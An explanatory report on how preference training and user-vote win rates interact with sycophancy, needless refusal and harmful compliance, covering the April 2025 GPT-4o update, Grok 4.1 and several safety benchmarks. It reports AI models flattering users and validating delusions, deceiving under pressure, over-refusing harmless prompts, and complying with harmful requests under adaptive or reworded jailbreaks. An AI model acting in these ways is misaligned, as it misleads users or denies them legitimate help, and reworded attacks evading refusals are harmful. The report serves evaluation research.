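Training a model to have a trait that users like can also change its other behavior. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested warmth in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on answers they had rewritten to sound more caring while keeping the same content.

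The warmer models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and about conspiracy theories, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to sound colder did not show the same decline, so the cause was probably the warmth itself and not simply the additional training.

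The warmer models did about as well as before on standard knowledge and mathematics tests and still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only those results would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers trained the models on example answers rather than through preference tuning, and they did not measure win rates. Their findings bear on win rates only if voters prefer warmer replies. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that plausible, since participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. A developer who made a model warmer to win votes could therefore increase sycophancy without rewarding any false statements.

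### How the labels affect over-refusal

Over-refusal also depends on the preference labels. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested what happens to refusals when the answers stay the same but the better one is chosen by a different method.

In their labelling method, Llama 3.3 70B first tags each prompt and answer for features such as topic, whether the user is asking for instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the tags into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Under these rules, two refusals of the same prompt never form a training pair, which excludes the kind of pair that caused trouble in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

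The method produced 465 pairs. In 373, a helpful answer ranked above a needless refusal, and in 90, a justified refusal ranked above harmful help. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on these pairs five times, changing only the random seed. On average, the model refused 40.8% of 1,319 borderline prompts and 85.0% of 655 toxic ones. The rate for borderline prompts varied by less than one percentage point between runs. Without the model's refusal rates before training, these figures do not show whether it refused more or less after training.

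For the more informative comparison, Lyu and Rahmani trained the model again on 443 of the pairs in two separate runs, one with the rule-based labels and one with labels from Llama 3.3 70B acting directly as a judge. The two sets of labels differed on 93 pairs (21%).

| Source of the labels | Borderline prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Model judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |

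The judge's labels led to about 5 points more over-refusal, or about 67 more refusals on the 1,319 borderline prompts, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. A developer who tested only toxic prompts would have thought the two sets of labels were equally good.

The pairs were selected using the rules, so this comparison is not a general test of rules against judges. A simple text search identified the refusals, and a length limit cut off most of the answers to borderline prompts. The lower refusal rate therefore does not prove that users would have received more useful answers.

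The rules also depend on accurate tags. In a check of 200 prompts against the majority view of six people, the tagging model wrongly marked 43 as requests for step-by-step instructions and missed none. On a sensitive topic, this tag makes a refusal count as justified, so these errors push the model being trained towards refusing harmless questions.

### Preference tuning as a remedy for over-refusal

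Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a chat model for businesses, gives the main evidence that preference tuning can help. It reports that preference tuning was "crucial in limiting over-refusal" in both the small model (8 billion parameters) and the full one (111 billion), but made the models safer less efficiently than training on example answers did.

The developers therefore used example answers to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests and preference pairs to teach it to be helpful, giving the two equal weight in that stage of training. To stop the model from refusing too readily, they included factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless prompts worded like unsafe ones.

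A final stage, mostly preference tuning, had the largest effect on the model's ability to answer both safely and helpfully. It also raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 43.2% to 50.4% in human comparisons on general prompts. Cohere does not report separate safety scores from before and after this stage in its main results, so the size of the safety gain is unclear.

The finished model's rate of safe answers averaged 70.4% across five kinds of harmful content, up from 30.2% for the company's previous model. Over-refusal fell from 4.8% to 1.1% on a public set of borderline prompts, but rose from 5.3% to 7.1% on the company's own set. Many other parts of the training had also changed, so these differences cannot be attributed to preference tuning alone.

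The same report shows that even a win rate meant to measure safety can mislead. A panel of model judges compared answers to potentially harmful prompts and chose the safer one, or the better-written one if both were equally safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A. But when judges assessed each answer separately, they rated 80.0% of Claude's answers safe and 70.4% of Command A's. Cohere explains that Command A often engages with a sensitive question where Claude gives a general refusal. If both answers are safe, the refusal then loses on quality.

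### What decides the direction of change

The effect of training on a preference comparison depends on the prompt, the two answers and the model's earlier behavior. Ranking help above refusal corrects a fault if the model has been refusing a harmless request, but the same ranking on a harmful prompt teaches harmful compliance. Cohere could therefore use preference pairs to reduce over-refusal, while a developer who trained on Arena votes without separating harmless prompts from harmful ones would risk reducing over-refusal and increasing harmful compliance at the same time.

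The answers being compared matter as much as their ranking. If both are refusals, the comparison gives no information about whether to refuse or help, and DPO may move the model in the wrong direction. If one is a refusal and the other gives dangerous instructions, the model has no example of a safe and useful reply. Safe-completion training addresses this by rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits.

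When the training data contains no relevant prompts, a developer cannot predict from the labels which way a model's behaviour will shift. The MiniMax agent's last round of training was on maths problems, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the tone of their models' answers. Neither kind of training was meant to change how a model handles harmful requests or false beliefs, and the changes showed up only in separate tests of those behaviours.

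## Chatbot releases in which preference and sycophancy rose together

Most of the models in these experiments never reached the public. Two that were released in 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4.1, were more sycophantic than their predecessors, even though users preferred them in tests before their full release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April.

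OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the April update. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes including fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

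A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$3w - 2(1 - w) = 5w - 2$$

Training favours the frank answer when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one when w is above 0.4, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

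The update went through four kinds of checks before release, including an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff members' impressions after extended use | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
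| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release checked mainly for harmful compliance, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

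OpenAI could presumably calculate a win rate for the update from the side-by-side preferences in the A/B tests. It has not published one, or a sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much preference or sycophancy changed.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article gives no percentages.

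The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, staff who talked to the model noticed a problem that had not shown up in the test results.

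ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery immediately after the release. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that is pleasant in one answer may become tiresome over several days. But people who complain in public are not a random sample of users, so their complaints do not show that most users had stopped preferring HH.

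OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can approve several small increases in sycophancy in a row.

Users' votes on answers may have shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted on a personal website, reports that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, collected in ChatGPT millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff had warned that relying too much on such data could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, much of GPT-4o's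 appeal probably came from its manner rather than its ability.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a less flattering model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

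Side-by-side comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave mixed results. Evaluators working for the data company Surge AI preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. Counting ties as half, GPT-4o's win rate was 52.5%. Surge AI nonetheless describes GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend". VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results from a public website preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence because these people chose to take the test and to share the outcome.

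GPT-5 had other improvements that may have made up for any votes it lost by flattering people less. A near-even result therefore does not show that users were indifferent to flattery. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it took account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When the company moved to shut GPT-4o down in early 2026, a small group of users begged it not to.

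### Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI published the two kinds of figure that are missing for GPT-4o. Its announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reports that in blind comparisons on live traffic during the first two weeks of the month, users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous production model 64.78% of the time. This is equivalent to a lead of about 106 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Grok 4.1's two modes also took first and second place on LMArena's text leaderboard, where Grok 4 ranked 33rd.

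xAI had trained the model for style, personality and helpfulness, using reasoning models as reward models. As an example of the result, the announcement gives two replies to a user who misses their cat. The older model offers brief sympathy and asks for a favourite memory, while Grok 4.1 writes a longer and more tender reply that ends with a heart.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), released the same day, contains the safety results. xAI measured sycophancy with Anthropic's 2023 test in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. It measured deception with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict its own stated beliefs.

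The card compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4, but the announcement does not name the "previous production model" that lost the blind comparisons. It could have been Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model from September 2025, which the announcement uses as the baseline for factual errors. The table combines the card's figures with those in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Lower is better in both columns.

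| Model | Sycophancy | Deception (MASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Grok 4.1 scored roughly three times as high on sycophancy as Grok 4 and nearly twice as high as the same mode of Grok 4 Fast. xAI writes in the model card that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked, but it does not give the score before that training.

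The evidence on deception is weaker. Treating the results as independent, the difference between two MASK scores has a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.49 is probably real, but the rise to 0.46 could be chance. Compared with Grok 4 Fast, deception barely changed with reasoning and fell sharply without it. Scores also depend heavily on the standing instructions, since telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful cut its score with reasoning from 0.47 to 0.21. A score of 0.49 is just under the limit of 1 in 2 that xAI's own framework had set on this test for release, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

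The win rate and the safety scores may not describe exactly the same model, because the blind comparisons used preliminary builds. xAI also does not report how many comparisons it ran or how it counted ties. A win rate near 65% doesn't show whether people preferred Grok 4.1 for its agreeableness, its writing or its lower rate of factual errors.

### Harmful requests

xAI's published results do not establish that Grok 4.1 blocks harmful use better than Grok 4, although The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* says the model card shows improvements. In xAI's own test, Grok 4's answer rate on harmful requests was 0.00, while Grok 4.1's was 0.07 with reasoning and 0.05 without. xAI says these results are not directly comparable because it mistakenly ran only the English prompts for the earlier cards, while the new results cover six languages. On AgentHarm,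 a test of malicious multi-step tasks, Grok 4.1 matched Grok 4's score of 0.14 with reasoning and did better without it, at 0.04.

A more direct comparison appeared nearly five months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI tested three generations of its models with an automated tool that builds scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. In chat, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4. It also validated users' persistent delusions in 8% of scenarios, up from 4%.

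The scenarios put models under unusual pressure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often Grok 4.1 helped with harm in ordinary use. xAI does not report the number of scenarios, so the margins of error are unknown. Still, this is the best available comparison of the two models on harmful requests, and it suggests that Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4. The win rate and the leaderboard in November 2025 showed a large improvement.

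### Later versions of Grok

Grok 4.20 reversed the rise on the original sycophancy test. During training, xAI used a language model to judge how serious each undesirable behaviour was and lowered the reward accordingly. Where the table gives two figures, the second is for Grok 4.1 without reasoning or Grok 4.20 running as several cooperating agents.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
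|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Anthropic's test | 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Sycophancy, paired conversations | 0.36 | Not reported | 0.35 / 0.38 |
| Validating delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The second row comes from a test that xAI built from real conversations. Each pair of prompts contains the same question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, but the user says they believe aliens are real in one prompt and that they are not in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model's two answers differ substantially. Grok 4.20 was no better than Grok 4 on this test. It adapted its opinions to the user about as often, although it had become better at resisting a wrong answer to a factual question.

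The cards also describe Anthropic's test differently. The Grok 4 card defines the score as the relative change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer, while the Grok 4.20 card defines it as the share of answers that change. Both give 0.07 for Grok 4, so the calculation may be the same, but small differences between scores from different cards may not be meaningful. xAI published no user preference figure in the Grok 4.20 card, so we cannot tell whether reducing sycophancy made users less likely to vote for the model.

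By August 2026, xAI had switched to another internal test, in which the user confidently states a wrong answer. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports sycophancy of 0.04%, up from 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Earlier cards used fractions instead of percentages, so Grok 4.20's score of 0.04 means 4%. Because the tests differ, the figures do not show that sycophancy fell a hundredfold from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6. Scores this close to zero also make it hard to tell models apart, and the test does not cover flattery or the validation of delusions.

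Grok 4.6's rating for professional documents, based on pairwise comparisons, was 227 points higher than Grok 4.5's. Standard jailbreaks succeeded less often (0.04%, down from 0.73%), but the model complied with more of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT (3.9%, up from 1.5%). xAI had not yet put the model in its consumer apps when it published the model card, so these results don't show how chatbot users would have voted.

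### How often this happens, and why

User preference and sycophancy rose together in GPT-4o and Grok 4.1, but these two cases do not establish how common this is. The GPT-4o update is well documented because it failed in public, while OpenAI's other updates to the model received far less scrutiny. To estimate a rate, researchers would need preference and sycophancy results for every release, including those in which preference rose and sycophancy fell, but developers rarely publish both kinds of results.

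The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI has the best evidence, because its staff could examine each part of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff blamed the heavy weight given to conversations that users had liked, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs data. xAI has not explained the rise in Grok 4.1's sycophancy. Its training for personality is a plausible cause, given the earlier finding that training models to sound warmer makes them agree with more false beliefs, but xAI changed several things at once.

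### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of conversations, about 1.5 million with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

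Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, for example by replying "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed they were the target of a conspiracy. Conversations this rare have almost no effect on an average rating.

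Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across topics, so it did not arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

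When users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them, by adopting its value judgements or sending a message it had drafted, the share of thumbs up fell below average, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. People can regret a message once they see its effect, but someone with a false belief may never discover the mistake, so waiting longer before asking for a rating would not catch every harm.

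These ratings are not a win rate, because each applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't. But OpenAI added the same kind of feedback to GPT-4o's training, and the study gives a concrete reason why such feedback could reward a model for validating false beliefs.

A developer can weaken this effect by training a reward model on more than raw user feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, designed to elicit disempowering answers that take over the user's judgement, and used the reward model to pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random, so it did not favour such answers, as users apparently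 did, but it did not reduce them either.

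## Tests for harmful answers and needless refusals

A win rate does not show which kind of failure has become more common, so researchers also test for each kind separately. A harm test gives a model harmful prompts and measures how much real help it provides. An over-refusal test gives it borderline prompts and counts how many it declines. A model can score perfectly on one of these tests and still be useless or dangerous. Suppose four models each receive 100 harmful prompts and 100 borderline ones.

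| Imaginary model | Harmful prompts it helps with | Borderline prompts it refuses | Prompts it handles correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuses half of each set at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually tells the two sets apart | 3% | 4% | 96.5% |

The first model gets a perfect score on the harm test, and the second gets one on the over-refusal test. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference again, because the first three models each handle 100 of the 200 prompts correctly even though they behave very differently.

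Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses both harmful and harmless prompt sets to distinguish a model that has become better at refusing harmful requests from one that simply refuses more.

### Four tests for harm

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image, in seven categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. The researchers used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed requests that many people might make for a good reason, and wanted some that a search engine could not satisfy. In a small check with Google,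 one researcher found answers to half of 20 requests sampled from the older AdvBench, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with background material.

HarmBench measures how often a chosen attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request. A classifier trained from Llama 2 judges most of the answers, and any clear attempt to comply counts as harmful, even if the code or instructions are wrong. This rule separates a model's willingness to help from its ability. The first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. No attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack, so a HarmBench score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the attack.

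StrongREJECT, with its 313 prompts, grades how useful the help is. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a model judge decides whether the answer was a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula that combines these judgements, after rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

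A refusal is coded as 1 and makes the whole score zero. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which are to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A convincing answer can also be wrong, so a high score does not prove that the answer would have worked.

SORRY-Bench has 450 harmful prompts in 45 categories and 9,000 reworded versions that test whether a model refuses consistently. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) found that GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, refused 94% and 75%. Mittal first searched the answers for common refusal phrases, so part of each drop could come from refusals that used less common phrases.

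*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 500 prompts, which experienced testers wrote to get past safeguards after probing several leading models. The prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; political violence and terrorism; and crime and fraud. For each prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained specific kinds of dangerous help. Three model judges answer these questions, and the risk score is the average percentage that at least two judges answer "yes". All the prompts are single messages, so the test can miss failures that appear only in a longer conversation.

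The scoring rules can give very different results for the same answer, such as when a model responds to a harmful request with a warning followed by a vague and partly wrong version of what the user wanted.

| Test | What counts as harmful | Possible result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Any clear attempt | Harmful |
| SORRY-Bench | Full or partial help, even with a warning | Harmful |
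| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | 25 out of 100, if rated 2 for both |
| FORTRESS | The dangerous details listed for that prompt | 20 out of 100, if one of five is present |

### Tests for over-refusal

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, written by hand. The safe prompts look harmful, like a programmer's question about how to "kill" a thread in Python. OR-Bench generates such prompts automatically in larger numbers, and its hard subset has 1,319 of them.

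FORTRESS pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. One harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Pairing the prompts makes it harder for a model to do well by avoiding a whole subject. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses the same design for 1,235 tasks in English and Korean.

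A refusal rate is hard to interpret if the test mixes safe and unsafe prompts. In Mittal's tests, GPT-4.1 refused 41% of the XSTest prompts. A perfect model would refuse 44% of the full set, because 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. But a model that refused 100 unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones would have the same refusal rate.

Mittal's OR-Bench results appear to have a similar problem. The paper describes the hard subset as 1,319 harmless prompts in one place and 1,974 in another. The difference, 655, is the number of toxic OR-Bench prompts that Lyu and Rahmani tested separately. GPT-4.1's reported refusal rate of 48% therefore probably combines correct refusals with needless ones. In that case, its over-refusal rate could be anywhere from about 22%, if it refused every toxic prompt, to about 72%, if it refused none of them.

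### A test for sycophancy

Harm and over-refusal tests do not check whether a model flatters its users. xAI tested Grok 4.6 for sycophancy with prompts in which the user confidently states a wrong answer. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score, so this test also needs a counterpart. An evaluator could add prompts in which the user correctly points out a mistake and count how often the model refuses to accept the correction. The two sets together would still miss flattery that involves no factual question.

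### Recent scores

Some of these tests no longer separate leading models well. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored close to zero on xAI's sycophancy test and below 4% on StrongREJECT. A sudden rise from such a low score can still be a useful warning, as it was for the MiniMax-trained model in RSI Arena.

XSTest is too small to rank models that rarely over-refuse. It has 250 safe prompts, so a model that wrongly refuses 1% of safe prompts will refuse about two or three of them, and a model that refuses 3% will refuse about seven or eight. A difference of five prompts could easily be due to chance.

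Testing with plainly worded harmful requests can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models. When they asked directly, between 1.3% and 6.0% of the answers were harmful. An adaptive attack, which rewords each request in response to the model's earlier replies, succeeded on between 2% and 56% of the requests. GPT-5.2 had looked the safest when asked directly but was by far the most vulnerable to the attack.

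FORTRESS still separates many models. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard uses private prompts as well as the public ones. The lowest risk score on it is 8.2, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Two models from 2026 score much higher: Meta's Muse Spark (20.2) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning (20.5). But neighbouring models often have overlapping margins of error, so a small difference in rank may not be meaningful.

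The leaderboard also shows how harm and refusal changed between some earlier releases. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with extended reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 54.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 61.7 | 1.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its risk score nearly tripled. An over-refusal test alone would have shown only the improvement. Claude 4 Opus then did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, so developers can sometimes reduce one failure without increasing the other.

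The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same over-refusal score, but the newer version's risk score was 6.8 points higher. That difference is larger than the combined margin of error of about 5 points and suggests a safety regression that a count of needless refusals would not have shown.

Scores on the same test can also depend on the setup. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports a FORTRESS risk score of 41.6 for a model on its own and 33.0 for the same model with the system prompt that the developer adds automatically. The developer used one model judge instead of the usual three, so these scores are not directly comparable with those on Scale AI's leaderboard.

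### Refusal rates and harm rates

A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. Lee and colleagues tested the four GPT models both alone and inside five science agents, which add tools and instructions for research. A keyword detector counted refusals, and three judges based on GPT-5.5 decided whether answers were harmful. The figures below are for direct requests, averaged over three runs.

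| System | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% |

With GPT-6-Luna, the agent refused much less often than the model alone but gave no more harmful help. It gave two harmful answers out of 150 and the model alone gave four, which is too small a difference to be good evidence of an improvement. With GPT-5.2, refusals fell by a similar amount, but the agent gave much more harmful help than the model alone. Refusal counts would have shown a large change in both agents, so the harm test was needed to show that the GPT-5.2 agent had become dangerous.

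About 90% of the GPT-6-Luna agent's answers were neither detected refusals nor harmful. Lee and colleagues point out that such answers may be incomplete or technically wrong, although they did not establish what these answers contained. A model that tries to help with a harmful request and fails could become dangerous once it gets better at chemistry, so its refusal rate may reveal this risk before its harm rate does.

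The way evaluators combine repeated attempts can also change the result. When Lee and colleagues reworded the requests in the past tense, an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna gave harmful answers 22.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the model alone. But the agent gave at least one harmful answer in three attempts on 40% of requests, compared with 36% for the model. The agent therefore seems safer on average but riskier for a user who keeps trying.

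### Scoring safety and helpfulness separately

Refusal counts work especially badly for models that give partial but safe answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, studied this at OpenAI. They compared ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model when to decline, with safe-completion training, which teaches it to help as much as it safely can. The reward for an answer is

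$$r = h \times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer has an s of zero and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because h is low, while a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a lawful alternative can earn more.

Safe-completion training was meant to fix a weakness of refusal training. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused to give the same information when the wording seemed more suspicious. Many questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, so a model cannot judge them reliably from the user's apparent intent. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the specific instructions but suggested safety standards and other ways it could help.

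Yuan and colleagues trained two models the same way except for the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated the safety of each answer, chose the more helpful one, and then chose the one that better balanced safety and helpfulness.

| Measure | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
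|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The other helpfulness comparisons were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the safe-completion model's win rate in the controlled experiment was 61.5%. Reviewers also strongly preferred the safe-completion models for their overall balance. In this case, a higher helpfulness win rate came with equal or better safety, which was clear only because reviewers judged the two separately.

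Safe-completion training also made the remaining errors less serious. The share of answers that reviewers placed in the least safe category was a third lower than with refusal training. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These percentages exclude safe answers, so they measure the severity of failures rather than their frequency.

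A refusal count would have missed most of this because it would count a safe partial answer as a failure to refuse, so a model could look less safe just because it became more useful. It would also score a bare refusal the same as one with useful alternatives. On clearly malicious prompts, a model judge rated the safe-completion model's safe answers more than one point higher for helpfulness on a 1-to-4 scale.

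Even a count of unsafe answers can mislead if it ignores severity. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training slightly reduced safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and some of the scoring favoured that method. The model judge was instructed to give a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score, even if refusing was correct. But the human reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so their ratings are useful evidence of how the answers looked to people outside the company.

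### Errors in detecting refusals

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This can miss harmful compliance, because a model may begin with a refusal and then help anyway. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, with keyword matching, the length at which evaluators cut off an answer could change the measured success of an attack by up to 30%.

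A keyword list can go out of date when models change how they write. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 answers from 16 models to harmful prompts, mostly from SORRY-Bench. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. A detector that looked only for apologies would therefore show a collapse in refusals even if the models refused just as often. About 10% of the refusals in the study were implicit, with no direct statement that the model would not do the task.

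Model judges handle varied wording better, but they also make mistakes. In the refusal study, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all in 95 of 100 answers. It agreed with them less often on finer questions, such as whether a refusal also contained useful alternative help (83%).

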